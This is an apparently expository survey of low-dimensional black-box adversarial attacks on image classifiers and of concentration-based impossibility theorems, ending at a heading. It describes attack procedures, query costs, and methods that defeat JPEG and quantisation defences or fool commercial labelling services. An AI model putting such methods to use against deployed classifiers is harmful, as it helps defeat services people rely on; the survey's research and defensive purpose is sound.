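# Low-dimensional adversarial attacks and the limits of robustness theory

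## Adversarial perturbations and the puzzle of small searches

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "tiger cat" or "bus". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. The constants in those steps, called weights, come from training on pictures that people have labelled. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could take a picture a network labelled correctly and compute a change to its pixels, too faint for a person to notice easily, that made the network give a wrong label. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and a procedure that looks for one is an adversarial attack. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*,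 give the example of a network, VGG-19, that might recognise a tiger cat perfectly but answer "bus" once someone has slightly altered the pixel values in the right way.

Adversarial examples are older than deep networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces their use against spam filters back to 2004. It still considers it an open problem to design classifiers that are both accurate and resistant to them.

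Adversarial perturbations do far more damage than random noise of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51 per cent were still classified correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. They did more damage because of their direction, and most of the theory is about which directions have this effect and how an attacker finds them.

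### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel. The length of the list is the input dimension d, so each picture is a point in a space with d axes. The case d = 2 is enough to illustrate the definitions.

Suppose a classifier answers "positive" when f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is above zero and "negative" otherwise. The points it labels positive form the positive decision region, and the rest form the negative one. The line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 between them is the decision boundary. The classifier is linear because f is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant.

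The input gradient of f is the list of rates at which the output changes as each coordinate changes. Here it is (3, 4) at every point. It points in the direction in which f grows fastest, so an attacker who wants to lower f should walk the opposite way. (Training uses a gradient too, but with respect to the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input.)

At the input x = (3, 1), f = 8. The gradient has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so moving one unit directly against it lowers f by 5. The shortest perturbation that works is therefore (−0.96, −1.28), which has length 8/5 = 1.6. It moves the input to (2.04, −0.28), where f is exactly zero, which counts as negative.

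That figure of 1.6 is the margin. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, define the margin at an input as the classifier's output there divided by the length of its gradient there, and set it to zero for inputs already in the negative region. For a linear classifier, the margin is the true distance to the boundary. For a curved one, it is an estimate that assumes the gradient stays constant between the input and the boundary. Suppose the negative region is a disc of radius 1 and f(x) = (r² − 1)/2, where r is the distance from x to the centre. An input at distance 2 from the centre has margin 0.75, although the disc is 1 unit away. At distance 1.1, the margin is 0.095 and the real gap is 0.1. The estimate is more accurate near the boundary, where it matters most for small perturbations.

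Real image classifiers choose among many labels, often a thousand. We can still reduce this case to two regions by defining f as the score of the current label minus the highest score among the other labels. Dohmatob and colleagues prove their results only for two classes and leave the general case for later work.

### How large a perturbation is

Size can be measured in several ways, and the results can differ greatly when d is large. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The maximum norm is the largest entry, ignoring sign. In the example, an attacker who cares only about the maximum norm should lower both coordinates by 8/7, or about 1.14, which reduces the output by 7 × 8/7 = 8. This perturbation has a smaller maximum norm than the one above (1.14 against 1.28) but a slightly greater Euclidean norm (1.62 against 1.6).

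The budget ε is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. Theorists mostly measure it in Euclidean length, and ε has that meaning from here on unless another norm is given. Experimenters often prefer the maximum norm. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines classifiers trained to withstand perturbations of maximum norm 4/255 on photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Digital images usually store each colour value in 255 steps, so this attacker may move every value by up to four steps. With three colours per pixel, d is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. If every value moves by the full four steps, the Euclidean length of the change is about 6.1, whereas an all-black picture and an all-white one are 388 apart.

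*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only a linear classifier to explain why changing each input value by as little as four steps out of 255 can be harmful. Suppose the classifier has 150,528 weights, each either +1 or −1. If the attacker moves every value by 4/255 in the direction that its weight makes harmful, the effects all add up, and the output shifts by 4/255 × 150,528, or about 2,360. If the signs of the changes are random, the perturbation has the same size in either norm, but the effects mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 6.

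Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 per cent on the original pictures and 99 per cent after the worst perturbation of maximum norm 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits readable to people. They also argued that neural networks behave in a nearly linear way over short distances, and supported this by fooling several networks with a single step along the signs of the gradient. If that is roughly right, linear classifiers are a sensible starting point for understanding neural networks.

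### Attackers who may move in only some directions

So far the attacker could move anywhere within the budget. Suppose instead that the attacker can change only 1,000 of the 150,528 values. The remaining perturbations form a subspace V of dimension k = 1,000. A subspace of dimension k is everything one can build by scaling and adding k independent directions. These directions can be single pixels, smooth waves across the picture, or directions drawn at random.

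What such an attacker can do depends on the projection of the gradient onto V, meaning the part of the gradient that lies in V. When V consists of chosen coordinates, finding the projection is easy: keep those entries and set the others to zero. First rescale the gradient to length 1, which turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). The length of its projection is then a number between 0 and 1, the alignment α of the subspace with the gradient. For a linear classifier the attacker needs a budget equal to the margin divided by the alignment. At the input (3, 1), with margin 1.6, this gives:

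| Directions allowed | Alignment | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1.6 |
| Second coordinate only | 0.8 | 2 |
| First coordinate only | 0.6 | 2.67 |
| The line along (4, −3) | 0 | No budget is enough |

In the last row, the line along (4, −3) runs parallel to the decision boundary, so an attacker who can move only along that line will never cross the boundary. This attacker cannot reach an adversarial example even though one lies 1.6 units from the input.

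Dohmatob and colleagues measure an attack's success across many inputs with the fooling rate FR(V; ε), the share of inputs in the positive region that some perturbation in V, of length at most ε, moves into the negative region. For example, four inputs to the same linear classifier might have margins of 0.5, 1, 1.6 and 3, with a perturbation budget of ε = 2. If the attacker can move inputs in any direction, it can cover a margin of up to 2, and the fooling rate is 75 per cent. If it can change only the first coordinate, it can cover a margin of up to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the rate falls to 50 per cent. If it can move inputs only along (4, −3), the rate is zero.

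This definition counts any change in the classifier's answer, whether or not the original answer was correct. Ignoring correctness makes little difference when the classifier is accurate. The definition also assumes the attacker can find the best perturbation in V for every input, however hard the search might be.

### What the attacker can observe

In the example the attacker could read the gradient off the formula. Someone with that sort of access, who knows the network's weights and can compute gradients from them, has white-box access. Outsiders usually have less. They can send an input to the classifier and look at the answer, which counts as one query, and attacks that work this way are black-box attacks. NIST divides them by what comes back. In a score-based attack the answer includes numbers, such as a confidence of 0.83 for "tiger cat". In a decision-based attack the attacker gets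 the label and nothing else. (Brendel and colleagues also list transfer-based attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute network, computes perturbations for that, and hopes they carry over.)

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the whole gradient with one run of backpropagation. For an attacker who sees only the scores, the obvious method is to change each coordinate slightly in turn and measure the change in score. This takes one query per coordinate plus one for the original picture, or over 150,000 queries per picture. Google's image-labelling service charged $1.50 per thousand queries when Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) attacked it in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, so one gradient would have cost about $226. The method fails if the attacker sees only labels, because a tiny change to a picture far from the decision boundary doesn't change its label.

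### The puzzle

Many black-box attacks need far fewer queries than that arithmetic suggests. Guo and colleagues changed the classifier's label for 98.6 per cent of their test photographs after trying, on average, about one per cent of the available directions. NIST reports that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

An attack that makes few queries generally tries few directions. If it tries k directions and adds up the useful ones, the resulting perturbation lies in the k-dimensional subspace that those directions span. Dohmatob and colleagues call this a low-dimensional perturbation, and they took the success of such attacks as a hint that low-dimensional subspaces contain many adversarial examples.

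Earlier work gave little reason to expect such a small search to succeed. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an input would rarely hit. Brendel and colleagues noted that moving in one random direction eventually changes the label, but only with a highly visible perturbation, orders of magnitude larger than those from ordinary attacks. One random direction is therefore nearly useless, yet an attack needs only about a thousand directions, not all 150,528.

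The best-known general theorems about adversarial examples show that, for certain kinds of data, every imperfect classifier must have some. These theorems assume that the attacker can use all directions. Dohmatob and colleagues point out that the proof techniques cannot be used directly when the attacker is confined to a small subspace. The line along (4, −3) roughly illustrates why.

The successful attacks are therefore heuristics, which their designers justified by results without proving that they must work. This is still usual. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, observe that black-box attacks in general have no guarantee of success on a given classifier, and offer a method that does, under assumptions about the substitute network it trains. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives what it describes as the first theoretical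 analysis of one family of decision-based attacks, and identifies the number of dimensions searched as a main obstacle to their efficiency. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports that adversarial perturbations tend to lie near a low-dimensional subspace, and that existing score-based and decision-based attacks improve when they search only that subspace.

An explanation has to answer two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the subspace V contains a perturbation, within the budget, that changes the label. The fooling rate measures this. The second is whether an attacker with limited access can find that perturbation in a reasonable number of queries. Guo and colleagues rely on this distinction when they write that if adversarial examples almost always exist, attacking a classifier becomes a search problem. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in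 *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, consider a cautious user, who needs one query to check whether a classifier gets a labelled input wrong but may need many more to find out whether some small perturbation would change the answer. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) quantifies the second question with query complexity, which is roughly the fewest queries an attacker needs to do as well as someone who knows the classifier completely.

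The linear classifier with 150,528 weights of +1 or −1 shows that an effective low-dimensional subspace can still take many queries to find. Let V be the line along the classifier's gradient. This one-dimensional subspace has as high a fooling rate as the whole space. An attacker who knows V needs to try only its two directions, but one who doesn't must first find it, and nudging the coordinates one at a time to learn their signs again takes about 150,000 queries.

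## Attacks that search only a few directions

Papers on black-box attacks use "low-dimensional" for three different things, and a theorem about one of them need not hold for the others.

The directions that an attacker tries on a single picture span a low-dimensional subspace, which is different for every picture. The attack needs explaining because the attacker drew these directions without knowing the gradient, not because the subspace has few dimensions. Every perturbation lies on some line, even one computed from the full gradient.

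In some attacks, the attacker fixes a subspace V, such as the set of all smooth patterns, before looking at any picture, and then picks a different perturbation from V for each picture. The fooling rate FR(V; ε) applies directly to these attacks. If the directions are drawn at random, one has to average the rate over the draws.

The narrowest of these attacks adds the same vector, called a universal perturbation, to every picture. Dohmatob and colleagues treat it as the case k = 1, although an attacker confined to one line can still choose the vector's sign and length for each picture.

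Most of the attacks below date from 2018 to 2020, so their figures are historical. Researchers tested the attacks on networks that were standard then, such as ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, mostly with photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Several of the papers contain theorems, but none gives a lower bound on how often its attack succeeds.

### Random coordinate steps

SimBA, short for Simple Black-box Attack, is the 2019 attack by Guo and colleagues. It needs the classifier's scores. The attacker chooses a set of mutually perpendicular directions of length 1 and a step size, 0.2 in the experiments, and then repeats four steps until the label changes:

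1. Pick at random a direction not yet used.
2. Add 0.2 times that direction to the picture and query the classifier. If the score of the correct label falls, keep the change.
3. Otherwise, subtract the same amount instead, and keep that change if the score falls.
4. If neither helps, discard the direction.

In the simplest version, each direction is a single coordinate. Each accepted step raises or lowers one colour value of one pixel by a fifth of the full range, so the finished perturbation consists of sharp, scattered specks.

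SimBA is based on the idea that if the decision boundary is close, the attacker need not choose a direction carefully. Guo and colleagues checked how often a random direction helps on ResNet-50. For 73 per cent of single-coordinate directions, either adding or subtracting a step lowered the score. With a linear classifier, one of the two would always help unless the weight was zero, so the other 27 per cent roughly indicate how far the network is from linear at this step size.

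SimBA guarantees only a limit on the size of the perturbation. Its search directions are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the perturbation has length at most 0.2√T after T kept steps. Whether the label has changed by then depends on the classifier.

Dohmatob and colleagues' leading example of a low-dimensional attack is SimBA, which they write perturbs as few as "1665 random coordinates" and succeeds with over 98.6 per cent probability. In the SimBA paper, however, 1,665 is the average number of queries. Some coordinates take two queries, and some end up unchanged. Changing T coordinates by 0.2 each gives a perturbation of length 0.2√T, so the average length of 3.98 gives a rough estimate of T ≈ 400. The true average is probably higher, because a few long runs raise the average of T more than the average of √T, but it can't exceed 1,665, since each changed coordinate takes at least one query.

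Pairing the two numbers is also misleading, because the 98.6 per cent success rate comes from letting the attack run for up to 10,000 iterations. The median run took 944 queries, and a minority of long runs pulled the average up to 1,665. Stopping every run after 1,665 coordinates would have missed some of the pictures on which SimBA eventually succeeded, so the experiment does not give the fooling rate of a random 1,665-dimensional subspace. It still supports the broader point that changing a small share of the coordinates is usually enough to fool the classifier.

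A targeted attack, which must produce one particular wrong label, takes more queries and larger perturbations than an untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong label. SimBA reached a randomly chosen target label every time, but it needed 7,899 queries on average and perturbations of length 9.53. On Google's image-labelling service, it removed the top three labels from 70 per cent of 50 pictures within 5,000 queries.

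### Searching among low frequencies

The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses, writes a picture as a sum of waves, separately for each colour. Low frequencies are broad, smooth patterns, and high frequencies are fine detail. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, proposed searching only the low frequencies. They reasoned that these contain most of what identifies an object in a photograph, so a network probably learns to respond to them.

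If the attacker keeps the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, the subspace has 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 dimensions, a 64th of the original 150,528. To see what such a subspace contains, Guo, Frank and Weinberger first ran a white-box attack inside it, using the true gradient with its high frequencies removed. They report the mean squared change per value, which converts to these typical Euclidean lengths:

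| Dimensions searched | Success rate | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 100% | 2.0 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 3.2 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 4.9 |
| 147 | 56.0% | 4.8 |

This is some of the most useful evidence in the early papers because it helps separate whether perturbations exist from how hard they are to find. The attacker knew the gradient, so the failures at 147 dimensions are much more likely to be due to the subspace than to a poor search. At 2,352 dimensions, the perturbations were only 1.6 times as long as in the full space. For a linear classifier, that ratio would imply an alignment of about 0.63.

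They then put the same restriction on two existing black-box attacks. The boundary attack, by Brendel and colleagues, uses only the classifier's labels. It starts from random noise that the classifier labels differently from the original picture. At each step it adds a little random noise, moves slightly towards the original, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. With smooth, low-frequency noise, the median number of queries needed to get within a distance of 12.3 of the original fell from 4,020 to 1,128. The other attack, NES (natural evolution strategies), estimates a gradient from the scores of many randomly perturbed copies. With low-frequency noise, its median number of queries for targeted attacks fell from 22,389 to 12,444.

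The low-frequency boundary attack also got past JPEG compression and rounding the colours to fewer levels, two defences that clean up a picture before classifying it. It brought the average change down to about the same target size within 30,000 queries, while the ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either defence.

The subspace was not completely fixed, however, because the boundary attack chose among four cut-off frequencies for each picture. No single cut-off gave both a fast start and continued progress. SimBA also has a low-frequency version, whose median in targeted attacks was 4,854 queries, against 7,038 for single coordinates. The drawback of the restriction was that about 2.5 per cent of the pictures had still not been fooled after 60,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures, the restriction gave no advantage (353 queries on average against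 322).

Low frequencies also seem to help attacks for reasons beyond their small number. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, attribute the gain to the low frequencies themselves rather than to the smaller search space.

### Subspaces taken from another network

An attacker can also let a second network suggest the directions. The three best-known attempts differ in what the second network learned to do.

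*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress pictures. Its encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns the list back into a picture. The attacker searches over short lists and uses the decoder to expand each one into a perturbation. To choose a step, the attacker changes the list in a random direction, measures how the classifier's scores change, and adjusts the list accordingly. For the attack on Inception-v3, the list had about 3,100 entries, 1.15 per cent as many as the picture. Without this reduction, the attack did not succeed within 200,000 queries.

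Tu and colleagues also tried an untrained decoder that enlarges a small image to full size. The attack needed 14,229 queries on average with this decoder and 13,525 with the trained one, so most of the benefit came from searching smooth patterns. Enlarging an image is a linear operation, so the outputs form a subspace. A trained decoder's outputs generally form a curved surface, so the definition of alignment applies to them only approximately.

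*AutoZOOM* proves an upper bound on the average squared error of the estimated gradient, assuming that the true gradient changes at a limited rate. However many directions the attacker averages over, this bound never falls below twice the squared length of the true gradient. The bound is weak, because an attacker who always guessed zero would have an error of half that minimum.

*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) uses the gradients of other classifiers to choose which directions to test. The attacker first trains a few reference networks on similar pictures. At each step, it picks one of them at random and computes that network's gradient at the current picture. It then queries the target twice to decide whether to move its running estimate of the target's gradient towards or away from that direction, and updates the estimate before changing the picture. The directions are new for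 every picture and every step, so no subspace is fixed in advance.

Yan and colleagues also compared the reference gradients with random directions on CIFAR-10, where a picture has 3,072 coordinates. In random subspaces, the failure rate and the number of queries barely changed once the dimension passed 500, and at 2,000 dimensions the attack failed about 10 per cent of the time, roughly as often as in the full space. The attack did much better with the reference gradients. These also captured more of the target's true gradient when Yan and colleagues projected it onto both kinds of subspace, an early measurement of what theorists now call alignment.

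The result depends on how good the reference networks are. When they were trained on the same 50,000 pictures as the target, the attack needed 59 queries on average and failed 1.4 per cent of the time. When they were trained on only 2,000 pictures, separate from the target's, it needed 519 queries and failed 9.6 per cent of the time. Switching off random parts of the reference networks, which gives a wider variety of gradients, cut the failure rate to 0.3 per cent.

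An attacker can also train the second network to produce perturbations. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, trained an encoder and decoder whose perturbations fool several source networks. Their attack, TREMBA, starts from the encoder's output for a new picture, a short list of numbers, and uses NES to search nearby lists, querying only the target. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, classes TREMBA as a mixture of transfer and querying because the attacker needs white-box access to a source network. A targeted attack also needs a separate generator trained for each target label.

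Huang and Zhang's comparison is strong evidence that searching a small subspace helps an attacker only if the subspace contains the right directions. Each attack had to make four ImageNet networks classify images as "tench", a kind of fish, within 50,000 queries and without changing any coordinate by more than 0.03125. NES, which searches all the coordinates, succeeded 94 to 98 per cent of the time. AutoZOOM searched far fewer dimensions and succeeded only 26 to 32 per cent of the time. TREMBA, which also searches a small space, succeeded 96 to 99 per cent of the time with about a tenth as many queries as NES.

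### Searching with labels only

Attackers who see only the label usually work near the decision boundary, because small changes flip the label only there. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who wants a picture that looks like a cat but gets the label "fish". The attacker starts from a real fish picture and moves it towards the cat until just before the label changes. The attacker then adds 100 small random perturbations to this picture, each separately, and notes which ones keep the label "fish". The attacker estimates the gradient by averaging the perturbations, with a plus sign for those that keep the label and a minus sign for the rest. The attacker takes a step along this estimate, further into the "fish" region, moves back towards the cat until the boundary, and repeats the process.

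QEBA draws the 100 perturbations from a subspace. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of subspace, built from enlarged small images, low-frequency components, and the main directions among the gradients of reference networks. They conjecture that the best choice depends on the data, the smoothness of the network and the attacker's goal. They used the method against two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft Azure.

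Li and colleagues' theorem assumes that the gradient changes at a limited rate and that the B random directions are perpendicular to each other. The expected cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is then at most α√(B/k), where α is the alignment of the subspace and k is its dimension. In the full space, with B = 100, this limit is 0.026. In their experiments, a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions could reach an alignment of 0.5, which raises the limit to 0.052. (They put the expected value at around 0.06, which is more than their formula allows.) Doubling the accuracy of each step helps, but the theorem does not bound how close the attacker gets to the cat, or how quickly.

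SurFree, from 2021, skips the gradient estimate. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) explains its geometry. The attack starts from a misclassified picture on the boundary and works in a plane containing both that picture and the original. The line between the two pictures is the diameter of a circle in that plane. If the boundary is flat, the boundary point in the plane nearest the original lies on this circle, because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. The attacker can find that point by binary search along the semicircle. SurFree picks the plane by choosing a random direction perpendicular to the diameter, so after k rounds its perturbation lies in the span of the starting direction and k random ones, much like SimBA's. A later attack, CGBA, uses queries to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary and picks the plane with that instead.

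The method fits best where the boundary is nearly flat. Researchers first made that assumption for untargeted attacks. Sun estimated the boundary's curvature in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that it was much higher for ordinary networks than for networks trained to resist perturbations.

### The published figures side by side

These are the main ImageNet results from that period. "Length" means Euclidean length.

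| Attack | Attacker sees | Goal | Success rate | Mean queries | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, single coordinates | Scores | Any wrong label | 98.6% | 1,665 | Length 3.98 |
| SimBA, low frequencies | Scores | Any wrong label | 97.8% | 1,283 | Length 3.06 |
| Boundary attack, low frequencies | Label | Any wrong label | 100% by design | 2,926 | Length 6.98 |
| NES, low frequencies | Scores | Chosen label | 98.6% | 17,558 | Length 6.92 |
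| AutoZOOM | Scores | Chosen label | 100% of 50 pictures | 13,525 | Length 26.74 |
| Subspace Attack, on Inception-v3 | Scores | Any wrong label | 98.9% | 462 | Maximum norm 0.05 |
| TREMBA | Scores | "Tench" | 96.4–99.2% | 853–1,210 | Maximum norm 0.03125 |

The rows can't be used to rank the attacks, because the tests set different limits on the size of the change. The limits were so different that AutoZOOM's 100 per cent in its own test is compatible with its 26 to 32 per cent in Huang and Zhang's. On a picture with 150,528 values, Huang and Zhang's maximum-norm limit of 0.03125 allows a change with a Euclidean length of at most about 12, less than half of AutoZOOM's average in its own test.

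Success rates mean little for attacks that start from a misclassified input and shrink the perturbation, because these attacks have succeeded before the first step. Their query counts depend on where the researcher stops them. Guo and colleagues' SimBA paper lists the low-frequency boundary attack at 30,000 queries for a perturbation length of 6.34, while the 2018 paper reports a length of 6.98 after 2,926 queries. For QEBA, Li and colleagues plot perturbation size over the course of the attack, which is more informative than a single query count and length.

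### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

The old methods are still in use. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes SimBA as a strong baseline among black-box attacks. *GSBA^K* (2025), a score-based attack that targets several of a classifier's top-ranked labels at once, still draws its noise from low frequencies, using 9,408 dimensions for a picture with 150,528 values.

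Newer work has moved the label-only search into an autoencoder's latent space, the short lists of numbers into which it compresses pictures. Earlier attacks of this kind submitted the decoder's own picture, which is blurrier than the original. In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) decode both the original list and the altered one and add only the difference between the results to the original picture, so most of the blur cancels out. They search with CGBA's semicircles, and report that in targeted attacks on ResNet-50 their perturbations were a sixth as large as those of the best earlier attacks. An autoencoder trained on ImageNet also worked for pictures of places and faces.

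Khine and colleagues argue that taking differences expands the search space from k dimensions to as many as 2k. They prove only that the set of all differences between two decoded pictures has dimension at most 2k, if the decoder's output does not change too abruptly. That set covers every possible pair of pictures. Once the original is fixed, the differences form a shifted copy of the decoder's surface, which has dimension at most k. So the theorem does not show that an attacker has a larger space to search for any given picture, and the good results probably have another cause, such as the sharper images.

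Other recent work addresses the first step of a targeted, label-only attack, which is to find any direction that leads to the target label. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) consider directions that raise or lower every colour value by the same amount. Given a picture that already has the target label, they raise the original's colour values where that picture's are higher and lower the rest.

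They tested this on 5,000 pictures from each of three collections, moving up to the full range of colour values in the chosen direction. On ImageNet, the direction reached the target label 10.1 per cent of the time when the guiding picture had that label, and 0.5 per cent when it had another. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten labels, the figures were 38.7 and 21.5 per cent. GuidedRay therefore generates many varied candidates from one or more guiding pictures, tries each with a single query until one works, and then flips blocks of signs to shorten the distance. It had the highest success rate of the six attacks compared at every query limit from 500 to 5,000.

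Yuan and colleagues describe the motivation for this design as heuristic. Even with a guiding picture, nine out of ten directions on ImageNet never reached the target label at any distance tested, and reaching it at a large distance is a much weaker result than reaching it within a small budget.

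## What the impossibility theorems prove, and whether images satisfy them

The five best-known general theorems about adversarial examples, often called impossibility results, date from 2018 and 2019. They rely on concentration of measure, the property that almost all the probability lies close to any set that holds a substantial share of it. Many high-dimensional distributions have this property.

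### The argument on Gaussian data

Suppose each input is a list of d independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared length of an input is a sum of d terms that average 1, so a typical input has a length close to √d, or about 388 when d = 150,528. Suppose also that a classifier gets 1 per cent of these inputs wrong.

Suppose the classifier is wrong exactly when the first coordinate is below −2.33, which happens 1 per cent of the time. An input whose first coordinate is t is then t + 2.33 from the nearest error. Half of all inputs have t below 0, so half are within 2.33 of an error. Since 84 per cent have t below 1, a perturbation budget of 3.33 is enough to reach an error from 84 per cent of inputs, and a budget of 4.65 is enough for 99 per cent.

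No classifier with the same error rate could have fewer inputs near its errors than the one in this example. Its errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which dates from the 1970s, shows that among all sets of a given probability, a half-space has the fewest inputs near it. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) gives the inequality in this form: if the errors have probability p, the share of inputs within ε of an error is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

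The dimension d does not appear in that formula, but the typical length of an input grows with d. A perturbation of length 4.65 is 17 per cent of the typical length when d = 784, the size of a small picture of a digit, and 1.2 per cent when d = 150,528. Making the classifier more accurate hardly helps, since half of all inputs still lie within 6.0 of an error when the error rate is one in a billion.

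For other distributions, the concentration function h(p, ε) replaces the formula. It is the smallest share of the probability that can lie within ε of a set with probability at least p. If a classifier's errors have probability at least p, an attacker who can move an input by up to ε in any direction can cause errors on at least a share h(p, ε) of inputs.

### Five theorems

The theorems use different definitions of an adversarial example. Suppose someone retouches a handwritten 3 until it really is an 8, and the classifier's answer changes from "3" to "8". The prediction-change definition counts this as an adversarial example because the answer changed, but the error-region definition doesn't, because "8" is correct for the new picture. The corrupted-instance definition compares the new answer with the correct label of the original picture, so it also counts the retouched 3. The three definitions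 are nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and the changes are too small to alter what the picture shows. The fooling rate uses the prediction-change definition.

The choice of definition matters most for a perfect classifier. It has no error region, so a theorem that uses the error-region definition can't apply to it.

| Work | Data | Definition | Needs an imperfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
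| Gilmer and colleagues (2018) | Spread evenly over a sphere | Error region | Yes |
| Fawzi and colleagues (2018) | Made by a smooth generator from Gaussian noise | Prediction change | No |
| Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) | Any sufficiently concentrated distribution | Error region | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues (2019) | Bounded density on a cube | Prediction change | No |
| Dohmatob (2019) | Classes that satisfy a concentration condition | Error region | Yes |

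*Adversarial Spheres*, by Gilmer and colleagues, studies the task of telling apart points on two concentric spheres. On a sphere of radius 1, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the Gaussian argument carries over with every distance divided by √d. If errors cover 1 per cent of the sphere, at least half of the sphere lies within about 2.3/√d of an error. But the theorem covers only classifiers that make some errors. A classifier that measures the distance from the centre makes none, and it is also robust if the spheres are far enough apart.

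*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi) considers pictures that a generator makes from a list of Gaussian noise values. It assumes that the generator is smooth, meaning that a small change to the list makes only a small change to the picture. Suppose a classifier gives each of ten labels to a tenth of the pictures. The isoperimetric inequality then implies that at least 89 per cent of the lists lie within a distance of 1 of a list whose picture gets a different label. For comparison, a list of 100 values has a typical Euclidean length of 10. The result holds even if the classifier makes no errors, provided it uses several labels, but it covers only perturbed pictures that the generator could have produced from a nearby list. How far it applies to photographs depends on how well such a generator imitates them.

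*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) gives an argument that does not require knowing the best shape for the error set. Suppose that, for every set holding at least half the probability, all but a small share q of the total probability lies within a distance b of that set. Suppose also that a classifier errs with probability greater than q.

More than half of all inputs must then lie within b of an error. Otherwise, the inputs farther than b from every error would hold at least half the probability, and all but q of the distribution would lie within b of them. Since the errors hold more than q, at least one error would lie within b of an input that is farther than b from every error, which is impossible. A further distance b from the inputs near an error covers all but q of the distribution, so all but q lies within 2b of an error. For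 Gaussian data with q = 1 per cent, b is 2.33 and the total distance is 4.65, the same as the exact answer.

The argument applies to Lévy families, which are sequences of distributions that become more concentrated as the dimension grows. They include the sphere, the Gaussian, the cube and, if distance means the number of coordinates that differ, any distribution with independent coordinates. For 150,528 independent coordinates and a 1 per cent error rate, an inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues quote from Michel Talagrand implies that changing at most about 1,180 coordinates is enough to turn 99 per cent of inputs into errors. The resemblance to SimBA's sparse perturbations is weak evidence, because the pixels of a photograph are far from independent. The attacker in the theorem can also choose the best coordinates for each input, whereas SimBA draws them at random.

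Shafahi and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat pictures as points in a cube, since every colour value lies between 0 and 1. They need each class to be reasonably spread out. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere, on a scale where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has density 1. Suppose also that the classifier gives the class's label to less than half of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, who correct a misprint in the theorem, give its bound as follows. The share of the class that the classifier either gets wrong or can be made to relabel within a budget ε is at least

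1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

If a class spreads evenly over a tenth of the cube, its maximum density U is 10, and the theorem guarantees that at least 93 per cent of its images are either already misclassified or can be misclassified after a change of Euclidean length at most 1. By comparison, the cube for a standard ImageNet picture measures 388 between opposite corners.

This theorem holds for every way of dividing the cube into labels, including the way people would, so it applies even to a perfect classifier. That makes it doubtful as a description of photographs. If photographs of cats were as spread out as the theorem assumes, changes far too small to notice would turn most of them into pictures that people no longer call cats. That doesn't happen, so the density of real classes must be enormous.

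In *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob, who later co-wrote the work on low-dimensional perturbations, generalized the error-region results and used them to study the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. He assumed that each class satisfies a transportation-cost inequality, a condition that implies concentration and holds for Gaussian distributions.

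### Measuring concentration in pictures

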